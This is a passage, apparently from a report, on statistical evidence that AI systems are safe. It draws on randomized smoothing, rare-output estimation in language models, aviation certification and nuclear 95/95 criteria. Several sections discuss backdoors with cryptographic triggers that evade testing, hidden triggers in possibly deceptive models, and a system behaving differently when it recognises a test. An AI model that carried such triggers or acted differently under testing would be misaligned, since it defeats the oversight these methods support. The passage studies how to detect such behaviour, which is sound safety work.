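So no change smaller than σz can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The tester doesn't know P, but can find a lower limit for it by sampling noise. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence P is at least 0.99993. This gives a z of about 3.8, so the classifier withstands any change smaller than 3.8σ, even if the attacker knows every weight in the network and can search indefinitely. The tester only has to sample the noise, which the attacker can't control, because the theorem covers every change the attacker could make within that distance.

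The chance of error remains and applies separately to each picture. An attacker who could predict the noise would also escape the guarantee, as happened with primality tests that used predictable bases. Large distances require many copies because the normal distribution has thin tails. Doubling the safe distance to 7.6σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies, all in agreement.

Smoothing can even stop some backdoors from working. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a similar averaging method makes any classifier stable under small changes to its input, including one that a dishonest firm designed. This defense works only if the backdoor needs changes much smaller than the noise. A firm that knows how much noise the client will add can build a backdoor that uses larger changes. Adding a lot of noise also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

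Smoothing guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer, but not that the answer is right. It also needs a measure of distance by which attackers can make only small changes. Pictures have such a measure, but for an AI system that takes instructions in English or manages a power grid, it is often unclear what a small change would be, and an attacker may not need to keep changes small.

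### Estimating failures that no sample contains

A test of n runs with no failures can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ unless n is enormous. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies how to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs.

An older technique, *importance sampling*, makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate for that change. In the toy system, a tester can set q to 0.9 instead of 0.1, so that x climbs and always reaches 10. Each step up is then nine times as likely as in the original system, and each step down is a ninth as likely. Every run that ends at 10 has ten more steps up than down, so its true probability is exactly 9⁻¹⁰ times its simulated one. A single run therefore gives the exact failure probability, 9⁻¹⁰, or about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

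Such perfect corrections are rare because finding the ideal change to the simulator requires knowing where the failures are. Suppose the model also contains a fault that sends x straight to 10 in one run in a million, and the tester, who doesn't know about it, leaves its frequency unchanged. A thousand altered runs will almost certainly miss it. The tester will then get 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ every time, with no variation to suggest a problem, when the true probability is about 3,500 times higher. A sound upper bound requires a proof that no failing run has a large correction factor. Without the fault, the factor is 9⁻¹⁰ for every failing run, which proves the bound without any sampling.

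Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods of this kind on three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would output a particular *token* (a word or piece of a word) given a random string of tokens. They chose outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

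Two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the output more likely. Another method split each of the network's internal activations into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

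Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that estimate the probability of a failure without having to find one. Their example is a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone who understands the program can estimate the probability that a random input gives it as 2⁻²⁵⁶. To apply the same idea to hidden triggers, which it might reveal, they suggest testing a possibly deceptive model on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input it could receive in deployment. An auditor would then have to treat even a tiny estimate as alarming, since a trigger that needs a 128-bit signature has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. For this reason, they would define catastrophe so narrowly that the model could never cause one by accident.

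In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because it never found an input that produced them. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. They propose a method based on *splitting* instead. In the toy system, this would mean starting 1,000 runs at 0, keeping the 111 or so that ever reach 1, restarting 1,000 copies from there, and repeating this until runs reach 10. Ten stages, each with a success rate of about one in nine, give an estimate near 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ from only 10,000 short runs.

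They apply this to a language model's activations, which they sample from a distribution fitted to real ones. Their estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. The older method that tends to overestimate scored better under a rule that penalizes underestimates heavily. A cautious auditor might prefer that method, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because it only tends to overestimate.

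These experiments concern a single output token, which a developer could block. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deals with whole answers. It samples answers from a version of the model made unsafe by adjusting its activations, then corrects for how much more likely that version is than the original to give each answer. In one variant, the unsafe version writes the first part of the answer and the original model finishes it. The estimate is for particular questions, so it still depends on somebody asking the right ones.

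### Replacing samples with structure

ARC now wants to do without samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts its argument with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. If each condition has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas seeing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the catastrophe's probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. An AI system that pursues a goal could easily make them occur together, so the independence assumption needs its own justification.

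*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for simple networks with random weights. The algorithm calculates a statistical description of the activations, including their averages and correlations, layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. For a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the paper proves that the algorithm is more efficient than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

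The theorem assumes random weights, polynomial activation functions and normally distributed inputs, and it limits the average error across networks. A developer's network is not a random draw, because training selected it. ARC acknowledges that training might search through many networks and settle on one that is unusually bad by chance, in a way that no short explanation could prove. It proposes watching the training as it happens and recording such facts. If the estimator had to check everything itself, its running time would be multiplied by the size of the network's parameters. The number of runs grew similarly when a developer reused them in training, because m had to count every possible setting of the weights.

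ARC plans to eventually train models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. ARC accepts that the estimator would then have to stay accurate for a model trained to lower its estimate. No such estimator exists for the networks that AI companies deploy.

### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, try a method closer to practical use. They use a test of a few hundred queries to predict how likely the worst of 90,000 queries is to get a dangerous answer. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one, so they measure that chance for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest.

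Their rule comes from the statistics of extreme values. One query in n has a chance of at least Q(n) of getting a dangerous answer, and they assume that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a chance of at least e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million) and one in 1,000 has at least e⁻⁸ (about one in 3,000). −ln Q(n) has halved from 16 to 8, so it should halve again each time n grows by a factor of ten. One query in 10,000 would then have a chance of at least e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and one in 100,000 at least e⁻², or 14%. A developer could therefore forecast the danger from a test of 1,000 queries, even if every answer in the test was safe.

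This method was tested on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the test queries, forecast too low 72% of the time.

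A sampled bound from the same data would be much less informative. If 900 queries produce no failures, the clean-sample rule at 99.9% confidence gives a failure probability of at most 0.77%, which would allow nearly 700 failures in 90,000 queries. But that bound is too low at most one time in a thousand, while the forecast is too low about one time in three, and no one has proved an error probability for it.

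The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, that attackers don't adapt to the answers they get, and that the trend in the worst test queries continues. A backdoor with a cryptographic trigger would show no such trend, because a query without a valid signature leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, even if the signature is almost correct.

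## What aviation regulators accept as statistical evidence

Aviation regulators accept simulated landings as evidence that an automatic landing system rarely misses the runway, but they don't accept test hours as evidence that the system's software is safe. This distinction and the reasons for it matter because Dalrymple and colleagues hold up aircraft as an example for AI developers.

### One in a billion per flight hour

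The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every *catastrophic* failure condition on a large airliner to be "extremely improbable". A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody should expect such a condition to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. Its average probability should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limits are 10⁻⁷ for a *hazardous* condition, which might kill a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for a *major* one, which significantly reduces safety margins. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same terms in its rules for large aircraft, CS-25.

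The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted all the catastrophic failure conditions in Concorde's systems to have a combined probability below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every condition proved impractical, so they later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred and allowed each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have a combined risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

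That record also reflects a stricter rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Engineers have to assume that it will happen and design the aircraft to survive it. The only exceptions are cases such as a failure so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss it, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure is that implausible. The FAA therefore combines a nearly absolute requirement with a limit on probability, and says that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

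### How a fault tree reaches the number

Before an aircraft enters service, engineers calculate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ rather than observing it directly. They use a *fault tree*, which starts from the catastrophe and works back to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. If the failures in a combination are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities. They then add up the results for all the combinations.

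In an FAA example, a flight lasts 2.5 hours. One component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. Another fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the failure can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so it may already be broken with probability 4 × 10⁻³. The probability of both failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight. The example has seven such combinations, with a total probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

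A fleet that flies a million hours should have about four failures of the second component, so that component's failure rate is easy to measure. Multiplying measurable failure rates gives a probability that is far too small to measure.

The design in the example does not comply, even though its total is below 10⁻⁹. For catastrophes that take only two failures, one of them hidden, the FAA also limits the chance that the hidden failure is present to one in a thousand, and here it is four in a thousand. Once a hidden failure is present, the remaining failures that could complete the catastrophe should also have a combined rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less, but one group in the example has a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. These limits prevent a design from relying too heavily on one very small number.

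The multiplication is also valid only if the failures are independent. If the two components shared a power supply that failed on one flight in a million, the chance of losing both would be at least 10⁻⁶ per flight, a thousand times the calculated figure. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Manufacturers have to check whether fires, leaks, lightning strikes, shared sensors or maintenance mistakes could disable several parts at once.

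A fault tree is a small world model whose arithmetic amounts to a proof, but the failure rates it uses are estimated from samples. The FAA acknowledges that component data are usually not precise enough for accurate results, and accepts a calculated figure of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" the limit. It asks manufacturers to allow conservatively for uncertainty, but its guidance attaches no confidence level to the final figure, so aviation's best-known probability limit has an ε but no explicit δ.

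Some accepted inputs have differed greatly from later measurements. For conditions that require a stall warning, the FAA's list gives a traditional figure of one flight in a hundred and a later estimate from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre of four in a million. The traditional figure is 2,500 times higher, which in this case made it more cautious.

### Why software has no failure rate

Software faults are present from the first day rather than caused by wear, and a program fails whenever its inputs and internal state trigger one. Regulators therefore look at how the manufacturer developed and tested the program, and don't ask for a software failure rate to put in the fault tree.

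The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as a standard for airborne software development assurance. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is harmonised with the FAA document as far as practicable. The manufacturer assigns the software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that the hazard analysis used to set the level has to consider functions that do something unintended as well as functions that stop working.

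DO-178C then sets objectives for each level, 71 at Level A and 26 at Level D. Engineers must trace the code to its requirements and test it against them. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A and (B or C)", testing four of the eight combinations of true and false is enough.

Meeting all of DO-178C's objectives doesn't produce a failure probability for the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard as stating that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". An airliner can therefore meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ while depending on software whose failure probability nobody has estimated.

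A supplement called DO-333 allows formal methods to replace "some, but not all, testing", as NASA puts it. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation have used formal verification as a cost-effective alternative to testing. Airbus, for example, uses formal analysis to calculate the longest time a program could take to run. Cofer and Miller's *DO 333 case studies* applies three kinds of formal method to a two-channel flight guidance system and shows which certification objectives the results could satisfy.

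The FAA gives simulation more limited credit. A manufacturer that develops software from a design model can simulate the model in place of some reviews and analyses, but the FAA wants a detailed justification for each objective that simulation is meant to satisfy. A general statement that the software passed a billion runs would not meet that requirement.

### Why testing can't supply the missing rate

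*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, makes the classic case against measuring the failure rate of such software. They consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. A single failure would also be weak evidence of the true rate.

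Fixing faults as they appear would take too long to reach the required reliability. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, programmers removed six faults from a program and its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008. The target for a system that takes ten inputs a second is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

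Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently once in a million executions, at least two would fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But programmers make similar mistakes, so the failures are not independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule out rare joint failures either, since 100 years of testing would probably reveal none if they occurred once in ten million hours. Engineers can make independence plausible for hardware by using separate boxes and power supplies, but separate programming teams still face the same difficulties in the problem they are solving.

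Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the tester can skip the wait between inputs and finish testing in 16 days. They see little use for this in flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second and leave no idle time to skip.

Simulating the aircraft as well as its software extends that exception. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 100,000 processors would complete 6.9 billion flight hours in 69 hours, enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99.9% confidence. But the simulated hours have to represent real flight, and checking this to the same precision would take the real flight hours that the simulation was supposed to save.

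Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. With a prior meant to express ignorance, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without a failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has even odds of running that long again without a failure. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must essentially believe before testing that the system will run that long without failing.

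Littlewood and Strigini then look for evidence that could justify such a strong starting belief. If a development method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success. They thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems. The seL4 kernel is a later candidate for that kind of assurance.

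They still consider a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour a reasonable requirement, since it gives about a 10% chance of one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical limits that apply to everything else. DO-178C in effect grants that exemption. Some software does have very low failure rates, but people know this from the service records of many copies, which aren't available when a regulator first has to decide.

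Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical models of software failure. They describe a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 correct executions, so the next one is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February and could run for 35,040 hours before failing. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show that any of them can run for two hours.

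These examples rule out treating each execution as an independent trial, but not a sampled bound in which each run is a complete deployment that starts from a fresh state, with its date drawn from those on which people will use the system. Such runs would include the overflow and the leap day. A complete deployment may last years, though, and a sampler that stops each run after an hour has the problem Daniels and Tudor describe.

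The general industrial standard IEC 61508 allows more use of statistical evidence. An advisory annex lists 4.6 billion hours of failure-free operation as the amount needed for the standard's highest safety level at 99% confidence. This is the clean-sample rule with ε = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The annex allows sampled bounds in principle, but very few products could meet this requirement.

### Automatic landing

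An automatic landing is short, and engineers can define a bad one exactly. Under EASA's all-weather rules, CS-AWO, the probability that the wheels touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway should be at most 10⁻⁶. The same limit applies to touching down too far along the runway, and to landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline of a runway 45 metres wide.

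To estimate these probabilities, engineers simulate many landings with random values for the wind, the aircraft's weight, the errors in the radio guidance and other conditions. The clean-sample rule would require about 6.9 million simulated landings for a limit of 10⁻⁶ at 99.9% confidence, which a modern computer can easily run. When computers were slower, engineers ran thousands and extrapolated from a curve fitted to the results.

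The rules also limit the risk in the worst permitted conditions, not only the average risk. Engineers have to repeat the calculation with each condition in turn held at its worst permitted value while the others vary, and the limit is then 10⁻⁵. This prevents a large number of calm days from offsetting a high risk in strong crosswinds. Similarly, the FAA requires a risk that exists only during landing to meet its limit there instead of being averaged over the whole flight. If an aircraft is approved to land in thick fog, the probability of fog is usually taken to be 1.

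Manufacturers check the simulator against instrumented landings by real aircraft. These landings are far too few to test the limit directly. A hundred successful landings with no failures, for example, show only that the failure probability is below 6.7%, at 99.9% confidence. The landings are much more useful for checking whether the simulator predicts the ordinary spread of touchdown points.

Suppose an aircraft's outer wheels are 5 metres from its centreline, so it can land up to 16 metres off the runway's centreline. If the sideways error follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation must be no more than about 3.3 metres to keep the probability of a larger error below 10⁻⁶. A hundred landings measure that standard deviation to within about 7%. But if the real standard deviation is 10% larger than the simulated one, the risk is almost nine times higher. The flight tests therefore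 provide good evidence about the middle of the distribution but only indirect evidence about its tail. Confidence in the tail comes from well-understood flight physics and long wind records. The traditional assumption is that crosswinds exceed 20 knots on one landing in a hundred, while newer data suggest three in a thousand.

The simulation covers a working system, a separate fault tree covers equipment failures, and DO-178C covers the software. Pilots can also abandon the landing, and airlines report unsatisfactory automatic landings once the system is in service.

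### Collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. The established version is TCAS, and the FAA sponsored its successor, ACAS X. To build ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and elsewhere wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move, then had a computer work out the best advice for each situation. The resulting table is too large for anyone to check line by line, so the evidence for ACAS X resembles what a developer might offer for a neural network.

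The engineers needed realistic encounters to test the table, but recorded traffic contains few dangerous ones. Lincoln Laboratory therefore fitted a statistical model to radar recordings of US airspace and drew millions of new encounters from the model. The usual measure of failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

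Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the system. The *risk ratio* is the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it. Dalrymple makes a similar comparison between an AI acting and doing nothing. Engineers also count the near collisions that the system itself causes.

A ratio is much easier to estimate than a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose one simulated encounter in a hundred leads to a near collision without a collision avoidance system, and the system prevents nine out of ten of these. A million encounters will then produce about 10,000 near collisions without the system and 1,000 with it, enough to estimate the ratio to within a few percent. The sampler starts from encounters that are already dangerous, and radar data show how often those occur. The result estimates how much the system improves on TCAS or on having no system, but it doesn't bound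 the absolute risk of a collision.

Other evidence supplements the simulations. The FAA flew ACAS X on test aircraft, and researchers searched for the most likely ways it could fail instead of relying on random encounters to reveal them. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved which advice is safe under a simplified model of flight, compared the results with a version of the ACAS X table, and found conflicts that random encounters could easily have missed.

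Both systems depend on pilots. In the simulations, a pilot is typically assumed to start responding five seconds after the first instruction. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew descended and hit another aircraft, whose pilots were following their own TCAS instruction, and 71 people died. Simulating more encounters in which pilots always follow TCAS would not have shown this risk.

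### The Boeing 737 MAX

A mistaken assumption about pilots did even more damage on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two aircraft, and both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

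Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds, so it classified the failure in normal flight as major instead of catastrophic. That changed the probability limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The ban on single failures also didn't apply, so MCAS could rely on one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, which could distract the crew.

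Suppose such a sensor fault occurs once in a million flight hours. If one crew in ten fails to cope, the rate of catastrophe is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁹. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in a thousand could fail. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would require testing about 6,900 crews in a simulator without warning them of the fault, and every crew would have to cope.

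After the first crash, the FAA made its own estimate. According to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly and still predicted that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying until the second crash, while Boeing worked on a fix.

The FAA says in its current guidance that calculating the probability of crew errors is "not currently considered feasible". A manufacturer that relies on pilots has to check that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. If they might not, the manufacturer has to consider the consequences and may have to change the system. Treating the failure as catastrophic would have required Boeing to remove the dependence on one sensor, whatever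 that sensor's failure rate, whereas a more accurate probability for the sensor fault would not have prevented the crashes.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Neural networks fit badly into DO-178C. Engineers can't trace an individual weight to a requirement, and a network's code may contain so few decisions that one test executes all of it. Regulators are therefore developing additional rules.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks developers to define the system's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a trained network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it, usually with a confidence level. EASA therefore accepts sampled bounds of this kind as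 part of the evidence.

The number of examples needed to bound a network's error rate depends on whether those examples were used in training. Suppose a developer wants to know the error rate to within one percentage point, at 99.9% confidence. The Okamoto bound requires about 38,000 examples that played no part in training. If the developer uses the training examples instead, a simple bound that covers every possible setting of the weights requires about 5.5 billion, even for a small network with 100,000 16-bit weights. More refined bounds require fewer, but for large networks they are often still too loose to be useful.

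Knowing an error rate to within 1% is far from enough to show that it is as low as 10⁻⁹. Developers hope to reach that level through system design. For example, a camera system that looks for a runway can combine many frames, and a conventional program can reject an answer that disagrees with satellite navigation. But one patch of glare may spoil many frames, so the developer needs evidence about how often frames fail together, which a generalisation bound for single frames doesn't provide.

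In November 2025 EASA published its first formal rule proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which builds on the concept papers. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The standard concentrates on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, so the system that flies is the one they tested. In this approach a statistical bound supplements requirements on data, design and testing.

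### What a general-purpose AI system lacks

A simulator has to predict where the wheels touch the runway for automatic landing, and how close two aircraft come for collision avoidance. A general-purpose AI system can cause harm through software, laboratories, financial markets or the people it talks to, and nobody has a short list of measurements that would reveal all of these harms.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the wind and radar records from which to draw test situations. They can record what users ask today, but a widely used AI system changes what people do with it, whereas a better autopilot doesn't change wind speeds. Developers can compare an AI model with real use on ordinary tasks, as flight tests do for ordinary landings, but no well-tested physics connects those ordinary cases to rare disasters.

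The aviation cases also leave out adversaries. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, which fall under separate security rules. Unlike the gusts that affect a landing system, some users of an AI system will deliberately look for its weaknesses, and the system itself might behave differently if it recognises a test.

Aircraft also have backups. Pilots can take over from an automatic landing, and the last-minute collision warning matters only if several other safeguards have already failed. A developer could add monitors and other controls to an AI system, but would have to show that they don't fail together. This is hard if a monitor is another model trained on similar data.

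When the FAA can't define a meaningful probability, it sometimes requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. For example, it exempts emergency slides and lighting from the numerical rule because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. An AI regulator could do the same for harms that no simulator represents well. It could, for instance, require developers to keep an AI system away from certain equipment instead of accepting a sampled bound on how often the system would misuse it.

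## What nuclear regulators accept as statistical evidence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets reactor operators use a sampled bound to show that emergency cooling would protect the fuel in a major accident. The sample can be as small as 59 simulated accidents, compared with the 6.9 billion runs needed to support a bound of 10⁻⁹. This is the clearest regulatory precedent for sampled bounds, but it is easy to misread.

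### A temperature limit and 59 simulations

Water carries heat away from a reactor's fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, and emergency systems must refill the reactor before the fuel overheats. The fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called *cladding*, which become brittle if they get too hot and may then shatter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) therefore limits the cladding's calculated temperature in such a *loss-of-coolant accident* to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

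From 1974, operators had to calculate this temperature with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Later experiments showed that real temperatures would be much lower. In 1988 the NRC began to allow realistic simulations as an alternative, provided that operators estimate the uncertainty in the results and show "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits. The rule doesn't define "high", but the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) accepts 95%, mainly because engineers already used that figure in similar regulatory calculations. It doesn't require a confidence level. An operator who can justify a normal distribution may add two standard deviations to the average.

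Later practice added the confidence level. Under the *95/95 criterion*, an operator shows with 95% confidence that at least 95% of simulated accidents stay within the limit. In the notation used for AI verifiers, ε and δ are both 0.05.

The usual method comes from a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Let T be the temperature that 95% of simulated accidents stay below. A random run stays below T with probability 0.95, so n independent runs all do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. If at least one run reaches T, the highest temperature in the sample is a valid upper limit for 95% of accidents. For this to happen with probability at least 95%, n must satisfy

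1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95.

With 58 runs the left-hand side is 0.949, and with 59 it is 0.952. The engineer therefore simulates 59 accidents, drawing every uncertain input at random each time, and compares the highest temperature with the 2,200°F limit. The engineer doesn't need to know the shape of the temperature distribution, and the number of uncertain inputs doesn't matter. The requirement that all 59 runs stay below the limit is called the clean-sample rule.

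Hallee and Metzroth of Idaho National Laboratory warn in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (2017) that using 59 runs tends to overestimate the 95th percentile substantially. Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, measured the effect using about 2,700 accident simulations by the reactor maker Westinghouse. The true 95th percentile temperature in these simulations was 1,771°F. In 10,000 mock analyses of 59 runs each, the reported figure averaged 1,921°F. The average fell to 1,839°F with 181 runs, which allow an engineer to report the fifth-highest temperature instead of the highest. About 5% of the reported figures were below the true value in both cases, but by a smaller margin with 181 runs.

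An overestimate may restrict how operators run the plant, so they have a commercial reason to run more simulations. *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, a paper from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, attributes the small samples to the limited computing power of the 1990s and proposes hundreds of runs instead.

### What the NRC checks before it accepts the sample

The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004) approved a Westinghouse method called ASTRUM, which uses 124 runs. It needs more than 59 because it sets upper bounds on three quantities together: peak temperature, worst local oxidation of the cladding and total oxidation across the core. An operator who only wanted to know whether all three legal limits hold could count a run as failed if it broke any of them, and 59 runs without a failure would be enough. If none of the 124 runs fails, they support,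 with 95% confidence, the stronger claim that at most 2.4% of simulated accidents break any limit.

Most of the NRC's evaluation concerns the simulator, and very little concerns the number of runs. The staff compared the simulator with a 14-step procedure for judging such programs. Westinghouse had to identify the most important physical processes, freeze the version of the program, and test it against experiments that reproduce those processes. Because the experimental rigs are much smaller than a reactor, it also had to study the effect of scale. For each plant, the NRC confirms that the operator has procedures to ensure that the simulated ranges cover how the plant runs.

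The approval covers only large pipe breaks in certain reactor designs, and any revised method needs a new review. After approval, operators must still report, under 10 CFR 50.46, any errors they find in the program that change the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F, and they must do so within 30 days. They have to add up the sizes of successive changes regardless of direction, so errors of +30°F and −30°F count as 60°F.

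NRC reviewers examine individual equations and lines of code. Framatome ANP's *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2003) includes NRC questions about lines of code that didn't seem to match the manual. The transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal-Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2002) shows that the staff thought Framatome was using a heat-transfer equation at wall temperatures where it wasn't valid, and brought 18 papers to support their view. Framatome replied that setting the heat-transfer term to zero changed the peak temperature by only a few degrees. The two sides still disagreed about the physics, but this sensitivity test had shown that the disagreement hardly affected the result.

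Even so, a 95/95 result describes the simulator. Shockling writes that no simulator is a perfect model of the plant, so engineers add pessimistic biases, and whether the real plant meets the criterion remains partly a matter of judgement. Small samples also give some accidental protection against simulator error, because they tend to overestimate the simulator's 95th percentile by more than large samples do. A rough calculation from Shockling's averages and standard deviations suggests that if the simulator's temperatures were 80°F too low, the reported figure would fall below the true 95th percentile in about a quarter of 59-run analyses and about 60% of 181-run analyses.

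ASTRUM also has to deal with nondeterminism, because nobody knows which pipe will break or how. For some unknowns, such as whether the site loses outside power, Westinghouse looks for the worst case and assumes it in every run. For others it chooses a distribution. Westinghouse treats a break as equally likely to be a complete severing of the pipe or a split, and draws the size of a split from a uniform distribution. This is weaker than the 1989 guidance, which applied the 95% test to the worst size of break instead of averaging over sizes. If 1% of the draws were breaks that always overheated the cladding, 124 runs would miss all of them about 29% of the time.

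### Why 95% is enough for this claim

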